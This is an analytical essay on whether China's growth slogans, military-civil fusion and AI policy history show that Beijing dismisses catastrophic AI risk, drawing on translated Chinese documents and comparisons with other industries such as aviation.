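# Do China's development slogans and military-civil fusion show that it dismisses catastrophic AI risk?

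## What is the claim that China dismisses catastrophic AI risk, and what evidence is given for it?

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control, through accident, misuse or the system's own behaviour. The strongest AI systems come from the United States and China, and American debates about how to handle the risk usually turn to what China would do. Many American politicians, investors and security analysts expect China's party-state (the Chinese Communist Party and the government it directs) to ignore the danger. If they are right, restraint by American companies would only let a less careful rival take the lead.

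In *How China Thinks About AI*, the American journalist Derek Thompson (2026) described an argument he often hears. According to this argument, America must slow AI development before someone builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can slow down only if China does. China won't, so America can't. Thompson added that many clever people in the industry had told him they were not experts on China and then based their whole case on what China would do.

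Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, gave a shorter version on CNN on 13 September 2026: "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us," according to the Fox News report *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026). A day earlier, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had expressed a similar worry but wanted a slowdown. He wrote that America could slow only as far as its lead over authoritarian governments allowed, so he asked for tighter controls on chip exports to China, according to Sheehan and Zhuang's *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (2026).

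People who predict that China "won't slow down" tend to argue that its leaders do not take the danger seriously, but the prediction could be right even if that claim is wrong. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Thompson that the two countries really are in something like a prisoner's dilemma. In that situation, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Two governments could therefore both race even if both dreaded the outcome. Their reasons for racing matter in negotiations, because a government that thinks the danger is imaginary has little to gain from a mutual limit, while one that races for fear of losing might accept a limit if it could check that its rival was keeping to it.

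### The claim in its holders' words

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies, made one of the best-known versions of this claim in his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World". He argued that China's leaders openly view AI as a means of authoritarian control over their population and intend to spread that model abroad through 5G networks, infrastructure loans and apps such as TikTok. He therefore called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes this line to illustrate the view that China threatens the existence of American democracy and that America must win at all costs. A month after the essay, Fortune (2023) reported that Andreessen drew the same inference from Chinese companies' strength in AI security cameras. He also said that when someone mentions China in talks with Washington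 officials, the conversation shifts to the need for American AI to succeed.

Andreessen's evidence concerns what Chinese leaders want to use AI for. He did not accuse them of neglecting catastrophic risk. In the same essay he rejected the idea that AI could kill everyone, so in his view there was no such risk to neglect. His evidence shows that Chinese leaders are careless about losing control of AI only if we also assume that rulers who want AI for control do not worry about AI that nobody controls. He offered no argument for that assumption, and it is far from obvious.

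A similar shift from one risk to another occurred in Congress. At a June 2025 hearing of the House committee on China, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight a machine army (U.S. Congress, 2025). He called the machines a form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities and can act without human intervention. He then said China was making "an all-out push to dominate AGI", which would "surveil and suppress us at every turn". The machines in the film are beyond anyone's control, but his warning was at least as much about a rival state using AI.

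Officials who worried about the Chinese military pointed to military-civil fusion (军民融合), the Chinese policy of sharing technology, people and money between the civilian economy and the armed forces. The U.S. State Department said in 2020 that the Party expects AI to drive the next revolution in warfare, and expects the first country to apply it to win military dominance. A one-page State Department summary called fusion an "aggressive, national strategy" that removes the barriers between civilian research and the defence industry. Mike Pompeo, then Secretary of State, raised the same concern with Silicon Valley executives in January 2020. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai, writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021), described fusion as a "key analytic driver" of the growing rivalry between the two countries. This evidence concerns how useful Chinese leaders think AI will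 be in war, and people who expect a weapon to be decisive may also fear accidents with it.

The closest thing to an outright charge of dismissiveness is a 2024 essay published by the Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank. It begins in May 2017, when AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie at the board game go. Within two months the State Council issued the New Generation AI Development Plan, which aims to make China a world-leading AI power by 2030. According to the essay, Party leaders saw the future "not as something to fear but something to seize". It treats the plan, military-civil fusion, investment and the surveillance of Uighurs in Xinjiang as parts of one design. It also asserts that any AI private Chinese companies develop automatically belongs to the armed forces, a much stronger claim than the State Department's talk of removing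 barriers. Yet the essay, which sets out to show that Beijing does not fear catastrophe from AI, mentions in passing that people in Chinese military circles worry that AI in nuclear decisions might bring on a confrontation faster than humans could stop it.

The American Foreign Policy Council's *Defense Technology Briefing Issue 26* similarly says that China intends to use military-civil fusion to lead in AI by 2030.

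These arguments have been useful to the people who make them. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, traces the American fear of losing an AI race to the 2017 plan and describes a series of requests that drew on it. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his organisation needed billions in public money; one official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook cited Chinese competitors when he argued against limits on facial recognition before the Senate in 2018. In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the White House adviser David Sacks praised the repeal of President Biden's AI order, which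 in his view had hampered American companies without regard for whether China would do the same.

A claim that helps sell something can still be true, and Transformer grants that some advocates of this one are sincere. But the history suggests that few of them had much reason to check the part about Chinese attitudes.

### Four kinds of evidence

Slogans come first, above all the Party saying "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", which seems to rank growth above caution. Military-civil fusion is supposed to show that Beijing treats AI as a weapon and will not let safety delay it. State targets, from the 2017 plan to AI Plus, the government programme to spread AI through the economy and public services, look like a race with a finishing date. And mass surveillance is taken as proof that the leadership will use AI on its own people without scruple, and so will be unscrupulous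 about its other dangers. (Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley have added an argument from China's record of disasters in other industries.)

The slogans, the policy, the targets and the cameras all exist. The dispute is over what they show about how the people responsible view catastrophic AI risk, and answering that requires knowing who those people are.

### Who decides

The Politburo, about two dozen senior Communist Party leaders under General Secretary Xi Jinping, sets the overall political direction. The State Council, China's cabinet, turns it into plans and gives orders to the ministries. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) answers to the Party through a separate military commission.

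In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, Lee (2026) sorts the bodies that deal with AI by what they mostly want. The Ministry of State Security, which handles foreign espionage and domestic political security, wants control. So does the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of the internet and AI services, which reviews algorithms and polices content. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planner, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology want speed because they carry out AI Plus. Local officials gain by building computing centres and showing that people use them. Lee admits the sorting is rough. The industry ministry helped issue rules on labelling AI content, and the CAC supervises the standards body behind China's AI safety framework.

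A smaller group of scientists and officials, linked to the Ministry of Science and Technology and the state-affiliated Shanghai AI Laboratory, works on catastrophic risk. Lee estimates that it has far less institutional power than the security and industrial agencies, and finds little sign of anyone arguing for restraint in the PLA's published doctrine. Lee is not writing as a China sympathiser, since the account is for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington group that Transformer counts among the influences on American efforts to contain China.

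A statement's weight depends on which of these bodies made it and when. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, gives the example of a principle that AI should stay under human control. An expert committee of the science ministry included it in a set of ethical norms in 2021, but these were soft law from one ministry and showed little about the leadership. In October 2023 Xi put nearly the same words into his Global AI Governance Initiative, which gave the principle the Party's highest endorsement. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, describe a policy that has swung between control and growth since 2017, as leaders' views of China's technological position and economy changed. A statement made when leaders were confident may therefore be a poor guide to policy when they are anxious.

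### What the risk is, and the trouble with *anquan*

Catastrophic AI risk covers events such as a pandemic that someone engineered with AI's help, a war set off by an automated system, or a loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system. It doesn't include harms such as biased court sentences, lost jobs or faked videos of politicians. Scientists everywhere disagree about how likely catastrophic events are and how soon they might come, as Sheehan notes, and some policy experts think the subject distracts from harms already happening. A Chinese official who doubts the risk would share that view with some prominent people in California.

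The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so it is hard to tell which kind of harm an official means. For years, senior leaders spoke of keeping AI *anquan*, reliable and controllable. Sheehan judges from the context that they meant national security and Chinese control over the technology, rather than whether the systems might misbehave. Rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes required companies to carry out *anquan* evaluations to catch politically sensitive content and protect citizens' economic and social rights. Translating the word as "safety" every time would make these statements and rules look like evidence of concern about catastrophic risk.

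In July 2024 the Party's Third Plenum, a leadership meeting that sets economic and social policy for years ahead, called for oversight of AI *anquan* (safety or security). The Party's own English version says "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", while Sheehan's more literal translation is "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system." Neither translation specifies the danger. The clause appears in a passage on public safety, after disaster relief, food and drug safety and biosecurity, while the Party addressed AI-generated content in another section. Sheehan concluded from this placement that the drafters had large-scale threats to the public in mind. Official commentary was more mixed. One explainer listed jobs, privacy and international norms, and a later article in the *People's Daily* called for research on "frontier safety technology".

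Some texts openly mix different meanings of AI risk, perhaps on purpose. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, published an essay on six categories of AI risk. Lee reports that the first was hostile forces using fake video and automated accounts to stir up unrest, and that Chen's first remedy was stronger Party leadership. When Xi says that AI must stay under human control, Lee asks whose control he means.

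### Five attitudes behind one word

"Dismissive" can describe at least five states of mind, and they would leave different traces.

| Attitude | What one would expect to observe |
|---|---|
| Not believing in the risk | Authoritative Party texts ignore loss of control or mock it, including in material for readers at home. The state funds no work on it. |
| Believing but not caring | Leaders mention the danger, yet skip even precautions that would cost them almost nothing. |
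| Caring but feeling forced to race | Leaders refuse to slow down alone, but take precautions that do not cost them speed and show interest in limits that would bind rivals too. |
| Caring but being unable to act | Orders come from the top and little follows: agencies quarrel, inspectors lack skills, companies evade. |
| Caring and acting | Binding rules address catastrophic risk by name, with tests, budgets and officials who can stop a release. |

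In the strict sense, Chinese leaders dismiss catastrophic AI risk only if they don't believe in it or give it no weight in decisions. The slowdown argument works just as well as a forecast if they care about the risk but feel forced to race. People who make the argument seldom say whether they think Chinese leaders dismiss the risk or feel forced to race despite it.

Disbelief is the easiest of these to test, since it should show up in what leaders tell their own officials. In November 2026 the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI in an "intelligence explosion", or runaway growth in its abilities, could form goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, notes that the article did not ask anyone to slow down, and that some readers may take it as the journal's own view. Even so, the article counts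 against the view that nobody in the Party takes the idea seriously. It doesn't rule out indifference, because people can describe a danger accurately and still do nothing about it.

Telling concern from indifference requires evidence of actions that involved some sacrifice. China signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI at a British summit in 2023, but Sheehan points out that the declaration placed no new requirements on its signatories and that Beijing had long feared exclusion from international rule-making. A government with no interest in the danger might have signed just to be included. Rejections of warnings about AI can also mislead. The foreign ministry called Amodei's September essay "fearmongering", but the essay also attacked the Party, and Sheehan and Zhuang found the wider Chinese policy community sceptical of a slowdown rather than opposed to it outright.

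Inability is the attitude that outsiders most easily mistake for indifference, because both produce inaction. Lee observes that Chinese AI companies worry more about breaking the rules on political content, which can ruin their business, than about distant catastrophes. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics described to Thompson another reason for apparent neglect: Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers and expect to borrow the safety work that American ones are doing. This approach depends on the American laboratories doing that work well, and it does not fit neatly into any of the five attitudes. It is also an attitude of companies, and the ministries above them may hold a different one. The PLA, the CAC and the Politburo may also differ among themselves.

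Diagnostic evidence, which is much more likely if one explanation is true than if its rivals are, would help test the claim. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a leadership that dismissed the risk would have a 90 per cent chance of adopting a growth-first slogan, and one that feared the risk but felt forced to race would have an 80 per cent chance. Someone who thought the two equally likely should, after hearing the slogan, put the probability of dismissal at about 53 per cent. Now suppose Beijing rejected an inexpensive safety measure that its rivals had already adopted and that would not slow it down. If a dismissive leadership had a 60 per cent chance of doing this and a worried one had a 5 per cent chance, the same person, starting again from even odds, should put the probability of dismissal at about 92 per cent.

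## What does the slogan "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security" mean?

The Chinese slogan, 不发展是最大的不安全, literally means "not developing is the greatest un-*anquan*". *Anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". Translators chose "security" and added the word "threat", which is not in the Chinese.

English versions of the slogan differ. Sheehan gives the wording in the heading above. In Berlin in June 2023, China's premier, Li Qiang, told the German president that "the biggest hidden security danger is non-development", according to the English-language report *Chinese premier says biggest risk is non-cooperation* (2023) by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. On the same day he told German executives that "lack of development is the biggest insecurity", according to the German broadcaster DW, which took the line from Xinhua.

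The slogan means that national stagnation is the greatest threat to security. Its verb, *fazhan* (发展), is the one officials use for the development of the whole country, including its incomes, industry and technology. English readers who meet the slogan in an article about AI may take it to mean failing to develop AI, but Chinese lawyers writing about a company developing an AI product normally use another verb, *kaifa* (开发). People who apply the slogan to AI are adding the claim that a country which falls behind in AI will stagnate or become weak.

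### Who uses it

Sheehan reported in August 2024 that Chinese scholars and policy advisers often use the slogan when they discuss AI, and he took it to mean that catching up with the United States remained a top priority. One of these scholars, Zhang Linghan, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, used it in the title of an analysis of China's 2023 rules on generative AI, according to Singer and Sheehan.

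Zhang used the slogan again in May 2024 in *人工智能法* ("AI Law") (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a debate about what a national AI law should contain. She called China a "leading chaser", ahead of most countries but behind the front-runner. She argued that in fierce global competition "not developing is the greatest insecurity", so the law should lighten the duties of companies that provide AI and leave them some room for error.

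Her footnote for the slogan cites a *People's Daily* report on Li Qiang's meeting with the German executives. Li was arguing against European governments' wish to "de-risk", meaning to depend less on China, and was not talking about AI. He told the executives that companies, rather than governments, should take the lead in guarding against risk, and that nobody should equate interdependence with insecurity. He made a similar case to German business leaders in Beijing in February 2026, calling development the only option for both countries to ensure security, according to Xinhua's *China-Germany cooperation the only optimal solution to address risks* (2026).

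The exact Chinese sentence also appears in the national security white paper that China's cabinet published in May 2025, the State Council Information Office's *新时代的中国国家安全* (2025) ("China's National Security in the New Era"). The white paper covers subjects from grain to the deep sea, and the sentence is in a passage on the economy. Neither Sheehan's article nor Singer and Sheehan's paper identifies a state plan, law or regulation on AI that contains it. The Cyberspace Administration of China's generative AI rules, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), instead commit the state to giving development and security equal weight.

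### From Deng's maxims to "coordinating development and security"

The idea behind the slogan is much older than Chinese AI policy. Deng Xiaoping, who led the market reforms that began in the late 1970s, made growth the Party's central task, and his best-known maxim on the subject was "development is the hard truth". The Center for Strategic Translation, an American translation project, explains the reasoning of the time in its introduction to *Uphold the Integration of Development and Security*. Growth would make China rich and technologically advanced enough to head off any challenger, so the Party could tolerate inequality and other imbalances along the way. Officials also worked under the motto "development is the solution to all of our problems", and their superiors judged them largely by local growth.

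By the time Xi Jinping rose to the top of the Party, many in the security services doubted this. Growth had brought in the internet and foreign ideas. It had also spread corruption, which the CIA had used to recruit informants inside the Party. A group of economists had separate doubts because they thought growth driven by exports and construction could not last.

On 15 April 2014 Xi announced a much broader idea of security, the "holistic" concept of national security (总体国家安全观). The 2025 white paper lists twenty fields it covers, including finance, food, nuclear matters, biology, data and AI. Political security comes first, and the white paper defines it above all as keeping the Communist Party in power and the socialist system in place. Development remained part of this scheme. *习近平安全观及其时代价值*, a study by Sun, a scholar at Shanghai's Party school, treats development as the "master key" to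 Xi's thinking on security.

Xi's formula "coordinating development and security" (统筹发展和安全) means that officials must pursue growth and security together. He described it in 2014, but it entered economic planning only in the late 2010s. In October 2020 the Party's Central Committee made it part of the guiding thought for the five-year plan that began in 2021. Jie, in *理论视野下的安全与发展*, dates the formula's present weight to this decision.

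Jie Dalei, who teaches international relations at Peking University, argues that development and security need to be coordinated because they compete as well as support each other. Money spent on weapons can't be spent on industry, and the Soviet Union eventually suffered for getting that balance wrong. An economy with spare suppliers and large reserves is harder to cripple but less efficient. A country that grows strong may also frighten others into trying to hold it back, and it tends to think it needs more and more to feel safe. AI isn't among Jie's examples, but development and security can compete there too, since a company that spends three months testing a model for dangerous abilities releases it three months later.

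The slogan states only half of the relationship between development and security, that growth produces security. The Party's propaganda department and the office of the National Security Commission explained the other half in a manual written to teach officials Xi's security concept, which the Party sent to its committees across China in early 2022. They spent a whole chapter on coordinating development and security because so many officials were struggling to apply the idea. They called economic development "our essential and foundational work", but also wrote, "Development and the improvement of material living standards are not everything." In their view, officials could no longer just rely on growth to bring security and must also use security to protect growth.

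This is evidence against treating the slogan as a summary of Party doctrine, although the manual does little to urge caution about technology. Its main concern is dependence on foreigners. It describes "strangleholds", points in the supply chain where another country could cut Chinese firms off from technology they need, as the Achilles' heel of the economy, and it calls scientific and technological innovation a matter of survival. The same chapter teaches officials that growth can't excuse every risk and that falling behind in technology is one of the gravest risks.

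In a 2025 white paper, the State Council Information Office called high-quality development the first priority and "not developing" the greatest insecurity. It opened the next paragraph with the counterpart, that there is no high-quality development without high-level security. In the same paragraph as the slogan, the office also called for matching the pace of development to what society can bear. A few lines earlier, it repeated Deng's maxim that development is a hard truth and added that "security is also a hard truth".

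The white paper also lists AI, along with quantum technology and biotechnology, as a field whose rapid progress brings risks that are hard to foresee. It describes the imbalance between innovation in new fields and the governance of their safety as a long-term challenge for every country. It promises a system for supervising and assessing AI *anquan*, as the Third Plenum had in 2024. Anyone who quotes the slogan from this document as proof of indifference to AI risk is leaving out these passages.

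The Central Committee has since made the formula one of the principles for the five-year plan covering 2026 to 2030, according to state security minister Chen (2026) in *Enhancing National Security Capabilities to Escort High Quality Development*. Chen gave priority to neither development nor security, writing that neither can last without the other.

### A plea against too much security

After Xi extended "security" to twenty or more fields, almost any restriction on business could be justified as protecting the nation. This was a problem for people who cared mainly about growth, and one way they responded was to argue for growth in terms of security.

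In November 2024, the economist Zhang Ming argued that China must not sacrifice development for security, because for a large developing country "development is the greatest security". Zhang is deputy director of the finance institute at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body, and a month earlier he had attended a meeting on the economy chaired by Li Qiang. He was speaking to a society of economists, and Pearls and Irritations' *Deputy Director of CASS Institute of Finance warns against excessive security concerns* carries a translation of the speech. He warned of the trap of "pan-securitization", or treating everything as a security matter. He suggested that whenever China concentrates on development, Washington may stir up tension on purpose to distract it, much as the American "Star Wars" missile defence programme had drawn in the Soviet Union.

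This restates the slogan in positive form, and Zhang Ming was using it against hawks in his own country. He wanted more flexible diplomacy instead, along with more room for small private firms, support for poorer households and a single national market. He mentioned AI only once, as a field that social scientists might combine with their own. Nothing in the speech bears on whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

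His complaint about excess also stayed within official policy. The white paper also rejects pan-securitization and says that China does not seek absolute security. This is partly a criticism of the United States, which the paper accuses of using security as a pretext for tariffs and export controls, but Chinese economists who find their own security agencies overbearing can use the same language.

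In the debate over an AI law, people who made this argument usually attached safeguards to it. Xu and Zhang (2024), two legal scholars in Chongqing, wrote in *人工智能立法* that the law should set a clear safety floor so that pan-securitization (treating too many issues as security threats) would not harm innovation. They thought companies could move faster if they knew exactly which limits were fixed.

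Zhang Linghan's proposals show what the slogan meant to someone who applied it to AI. She wanted to exempt scientific research and free open-source AI from the law, and to protect companies that had followed the rules from some penalties. But she also wanted stricter treatment for "critical AI", which would include systems used in vital infrastructure, systems with a large effect on people's lives or freedom, and foundation models (large general-purpose systems on which others build) above a certain level of ability. Developers of critical AI would have to assess and disclose risks and prepare for emergencies. The authorities would set up early warning systems and hold regular drills, because AI might produce unforeseen dangers.

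So the best-documented user of the slogan in AI policy proposed extra duties for the most capable models in the same essay. She did not name loss of control as a danger, and the duties were part of a bargain that would free most companies from regulation. Still, she plainly did not think that putting development first made the dangers of powerful AI unimportant.

The other contributors to the debate disagreed about how to balance development and safety. Yang Jianjun, a law professor in Xi'an, called safety the precondition for AI's long-term development and wanted it written into the law as a basic principle. Cheng Ying, who works at a research academy under the industry ministry, feared that uniform regulation would slow China's effort to catch up. She based her case for light regulation on Chinese doctrine and on the American example, noting that President Biden's order on AI imposed compulsory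 disclosure only on models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, and that Washington had gone easy on models already in use.

Such statements may not be sincere. Editors at the Center for Strategic Translation noted that the 2022 manual justified policies on inequality and technological innovation as security measures, although Xi had earlier defended reducing inequality as a matter of fairness and innovation as a source of growth and of clean air and water. They could not tell whether its writers believed the new reasons or had found that talk of danger was the easiest way to move a reluctant bureaucracy. The same doubt applies to the slogan. Someone who says that stagnation is the greatest insecurity may fear for the nation's safety, or may just want lighter regulation and know that appeals to security get attention.

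### The swings between control and growth

Singer and Sheehan's history of Chinese AI policy, which divides the years since 2017 into four periods, helps explain why the slogan became popular when it did. In their account, China's leaders use AI to drive growth when they feel technologically vulnerable and tighten political control when they feel strong.

| Period | How China's position looked to its leaders | Measures |
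|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Behind the United States in technology, with the economy growing by about 6.5 per cent a year | The New Generation AI Development Plan, heavy investment, very little regulation |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Level with the United States or ahead in some kinds of AI, with growth of 8.4 per cent in 2021 | A halt to Ant Group's stock market listing, a $2.8 billion fine for Alibaba, an investigation of the taxi company Didi, rules on recommendation algorithms (in force March 2022) and deepfakes (January 2023) |
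| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind again after ChatGPT, with growth of 3.1 per cent in 2022 and American limits on chip exports | Softer final rules on generative AI (July 2023), delay of a national AI law, a larger role for the economic planning commission |
| From early 2025 | Confident after DeepSeek's R1 model, but with a weak economy | AI Plus, rules on labelling AI content (adopted March 2025), closer supervision of DeepSeek and its staff |

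The sharpest turn came in 2023. In April the CAC published draft rules for generative AI that companies could hardly have obeyed, and by July it and six other bodies had issued a much milder version. *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点* (Kawashima 2025), a study by a Japanese law professor, also describes a sudden change towards innovation. Scholars had published objections and companies had lobbied in private. The economy was also in trouble, with youth unemployment reaching 21.3 per cent in June, the month of Li Qiang's trip to Berlin. The planning commission signed the final rules second, after the CAC, and in Chinese government the order of signatures shows rank. New regulations also had to pass a check on their likely economic effects. Zhang Linghan's article with the slogan in its title dates from this period, and Singer and Sheehan quote it because it captured the change.

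The controls that the government relaxed in 2023, which the CAC had built up since 2020, were mainly on information and political content. By easing them, the government signalled to Chinese companies that the Party would accept a little more risk of forbidden content in return for better models. There were no safeguards against loss of control to relax. In the same period, according to Singer and Sheehan, a growing number of senior academics close to the government began to call for action on catastrophic risks, including the loss of human control. The slogan and this concern spread at the same time, probably because ChatGPT had prompted both. Efforts to address the concern made slow progress and stayed largely among experts, whereas the demand for growth led to changes in national regulations within three months.

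The account rests on only four periods, which Singer and Sheehan classified after the fact. They argue that technological confidence and economic growth rose and fell together until 2025, so leaders always had an obvious choice. Their own figures fit this less well for the first period, when growth was healthy but officials thought China was behind. Policy was permissive then, which suggests that leaders' view of the technological gap may matter more than the economy. If so, Beijing would tend to loosen its rules when American AI succeeds and tighten them when Chinese AI does.

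The slogan was not just a product of anxious times, since the white paper used it four months after DeepSeek's success had restored the leadership's confidence. *Governance, tech key to healthy AI* (Li, 2025) reports that Wu Dong, chief engineer of the CAC, said in November 2025 that China would keep prioritizing AI development through 2030. The CAC is the agency with the strongest interest in control, so economic planners were not the only officials who supported growth. At the same conference, the vice-minister of justice, Li Mingzheng, spoke of AI's risks as well as its opportunities and used the coordinating formula (China Daily, 2025).

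### Which dangers the slogan outranks

Calling failure to develop the greatest threat means ranking it above other threats. For Li Qiang in Berlin, the lesser threat was dependence between trading partners. For Zhang Ming, it was American provocation and China's overreaction. In Zhang Linghan's essay, it was any harm that might follow from lighter duties on ordinary AI companies. None of them compared slow development with an AI that escapes human control, so none of them said which they feared more.

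In related Chinese texts, too, a threat to security usually means a foreign rival, an embargo or a challenge to the Party. *Chinese Assessments of AI*, by Rebecca Arcesati and Rogier Creemers, examines four newly translated Chinese documents. Creemers, who teaches modern Chinese studies at Leiden University, concluded that the documents put managing risk first, especially risk to the regime from unwelcome content and threats to national security. They also describe AI as essential to a new model of growth. The paper discusses an article by two Chinese academics who feared a world of AI "haves and have-nots" in which American companies kept a monopoly. Chen's essay of April 2026 describes technological competition between the great powers as "close-quarters combat" and cites the war in Iran as proof of what AI can do on the battlefield.

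Chinese writers can use the same vocabulary to discuss runaway AI. In *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (2025), Weng, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, asked how to prevent an AI "Chernobyl" and proposed safety thresholds and worst-case planning. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* reports that TC260, the standards body that the CAC supervises, wrote in September 2026 that self-improving AI might exceed human anticipation and control. The survey is by MIRI, an American research institute that campaigns against building superintelligence. A student and a technical committee can't speak for the Politburo, but their writing shows that the word *anquan* doesn't prevent people from discussing catastrophe.

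The *People's Daily* has also published nearly the opposite view to the slogan. One of its commentators interviewed Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and why safety should be the top priority. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) printed excerpts in English under the headline "Better slow than sorry", with a note that the views were not necessarily its own. One expert's interview isn't policy, but the Party's main newspaper probably wouldn't have arranged it if the slogan had already settled how fast to build such systems.

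The slogan is still fair evidence that people who sincerely apply it to AI would not slow down alone, but it is weak evidence that they dismiss catastrophic risk. A leader who thought that advanced AI was quite likely to kill everyone within twenty years would find it hard to call slow development the greatest danger, unless he also believed that somebody else would build the AI anyway. People who say it sincerely about AI therefore probably think that catastrophe is unlikely or distant, or feel that they have no choice but to race, and we can't tell which from the slogan. The slogan also helps one side in ordinary bureaucratic disputes. If a ministry proposed a safety test that would hold back Chinese models for six months while American ones improved, opponents could quote a State Council white paper against it.

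## Has putting growth first led China to neglect safety in other industries?

People who argue that putting growth first has led China to neglect safety usually cite poisoned infant formula, a high-speed train collision and the early handling of COVID-19. *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023), a *Foreign Affairs* essay by Drexel and Kelley, two researchers at the think tank CNAS, gives the fullest version of the argument that this record is a warning about AI.

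Drexel and Kelley start with Chernobyl. The Cold War's worst nuclear catastrophe came from a badly designed power station, operators' mistakes and a bungled government response, rather than from the weapons that people mostly feared. They expect AI to go wrong in a similar way, for example if an engineer accidentally releases a pathogen or a cyberattack spreads beyond its target. They think such an accident is most likely in China. They set aside the more extreme fears about superhuman machines, so their argument applies better to accidents and misuse than to loss of control.

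### How one disaster prepares the next

In Drexel and Kelley's account, Chinese leaders push a technology hard to catch up with a rival. Officials lower down see signs of trouble but keep quiet because they could lose their jobs for reporting bad news. When an accident happens, censors keep it out of the media, so the public can't demand reform, and business owners who face little accountability go on cutting corners. Because few people remember what went wrong, the country stays enthusiastic about the next technology. Drexel and Kelley call this "disaster amnesia". They cite a 2022 Ipsos survey in which nearly four in five Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 per cent of Americans.

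Kelley added in Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI* that whistleblowers in China have essentially no protection and rarely manage to alert the public. Many therefore have little reason to come forward.

Drexel and Kelley use the milk and rail cases to argue that even a public scandal changes little. In 2008, formula containing the industrial chemical melamine killed six babies and made about 300,000 ill. In 2011, two high-speed trains collided near the city of Wenzhou, killing 40 people, and the authorities buried wreckage at the site. Both disasters caused an outcry, and the government punished people and announced reforms. Drexel and Kelley say the reforms had "limited impacts on public safety", but they give no figures for food poisoning or rail deaths before and after.

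Their evidence on disease is stronger. In the 1990s at least a million people caught HIV by selling blood or receiving contaminated transfusions, while local officials suppressed the evidence for years to protect their careers. Many of those officials were promoted even after the facts came out. The government then covered up the SARS outbreak of 2002 for about four months. Afterwards it spent $850 million on a public health system meant to prevent another cover-up. COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan in December 2019, but Beijing did not acknowledge until 20 January that it could spread between people. By then seven million people had left the city.

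Chinese leaders spent $850 million on a system to avoid repeating SARS, which counts against the idea that they had forgotten it. The system failed because officials still had reason to hide bad news. The government later shut down whole cities for long periods at great economic cost, which is hard to describe as putting growth first.

### What officials gain from growth

Drexel and Kelley say little about how the Party rewards its officials, though this would explain much of the behaviour they describe. The Center for Strategic Translation quotes the scholars Joseph Fewsmith and Gao Xiang on why superiors long judged local leaders mainly by growth. Growth is easy to measure, and hardly anyone in government objected to it, so making it the main target avoided arguments about how to weigh it against softer goals. Growth also often made officials richer, through privilege and corruption. Health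 care, education and the environment suffered as a result. Safety is also hard to measure, because the accidents that inspectors prevent don't appear in any statistics, whereas a new factory raises this year's output.

It is less certain whether growth won officials promotions. The Center describes an enormous literature with studies on both sides. Officials may still have pursued growth because they thought their superiors wanted it, but research has not established promotion for growth as a cause of Chinese accidents.

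The criteria have also widened under Xi Jinping, and good growth figures alone no longer suffice. This might help less than it seems, because a mayor who needs both strong growth and a clean safety record has more reason to prevent accidents but also more reason to hide them. Extra targets improve safety only if somebody outside the mayor's control can find out about accidents.

### Airlines

In the early 1990s, Chinese civil aviation developed much as Drexel and Kelley would predict. Passenger numbers grew by 30 per cent in 1992. In March 1993 the state newspaper China Daily blamed a series of crashes on airlines that had "hurriedly expanded" and let pilots fly overtime, at the expense of maintenance and professional standards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China's Aviation Agency Assailed on Safety*.

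Pasztor (2007) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *How China Turned Around A Dismal Air-Safety Record* that crashes killed 550 people over several years. In June 1994 an airliner crashed minutes after leaving Xi'an, killing all 160 aboard, and the authorities eventually charged five mechanics with wrongly reconnecting part of the autopilot system. By then the government had dismissed its chief airline regulator, and his successor had approved the disclosure of scores of near-accidents, including some in which pilots had shut down engines in mid-flight. Boeing, worried that crashes would hurt its sales, offered free safety courses and helped China rewrite its aviation rules.

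Chinese regulators also threatened at several points to stop airlines from receiving new aircraft until the regulators had a safety plan in place and were confident the airlines took it seriously. A government pursuing growth at any cost would not have made these threats.

Crashes still occurred. Two in the spring of 2002 killed 241 people, though officials blamed the second on arson by a passenger. The leadership then put a veteran pilot, Yang Yuanyuan, in charge of the regulator and made clear that he too would lose his job if safety did not improve. Yang restricted the creation of new airlines, and his agency temporarily banned domestic flights after midnight. When a regional jet crashed in 2004, he let foreign investigators visit the site within hours. China also allowed the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, to audit its carriers and publish the findings.

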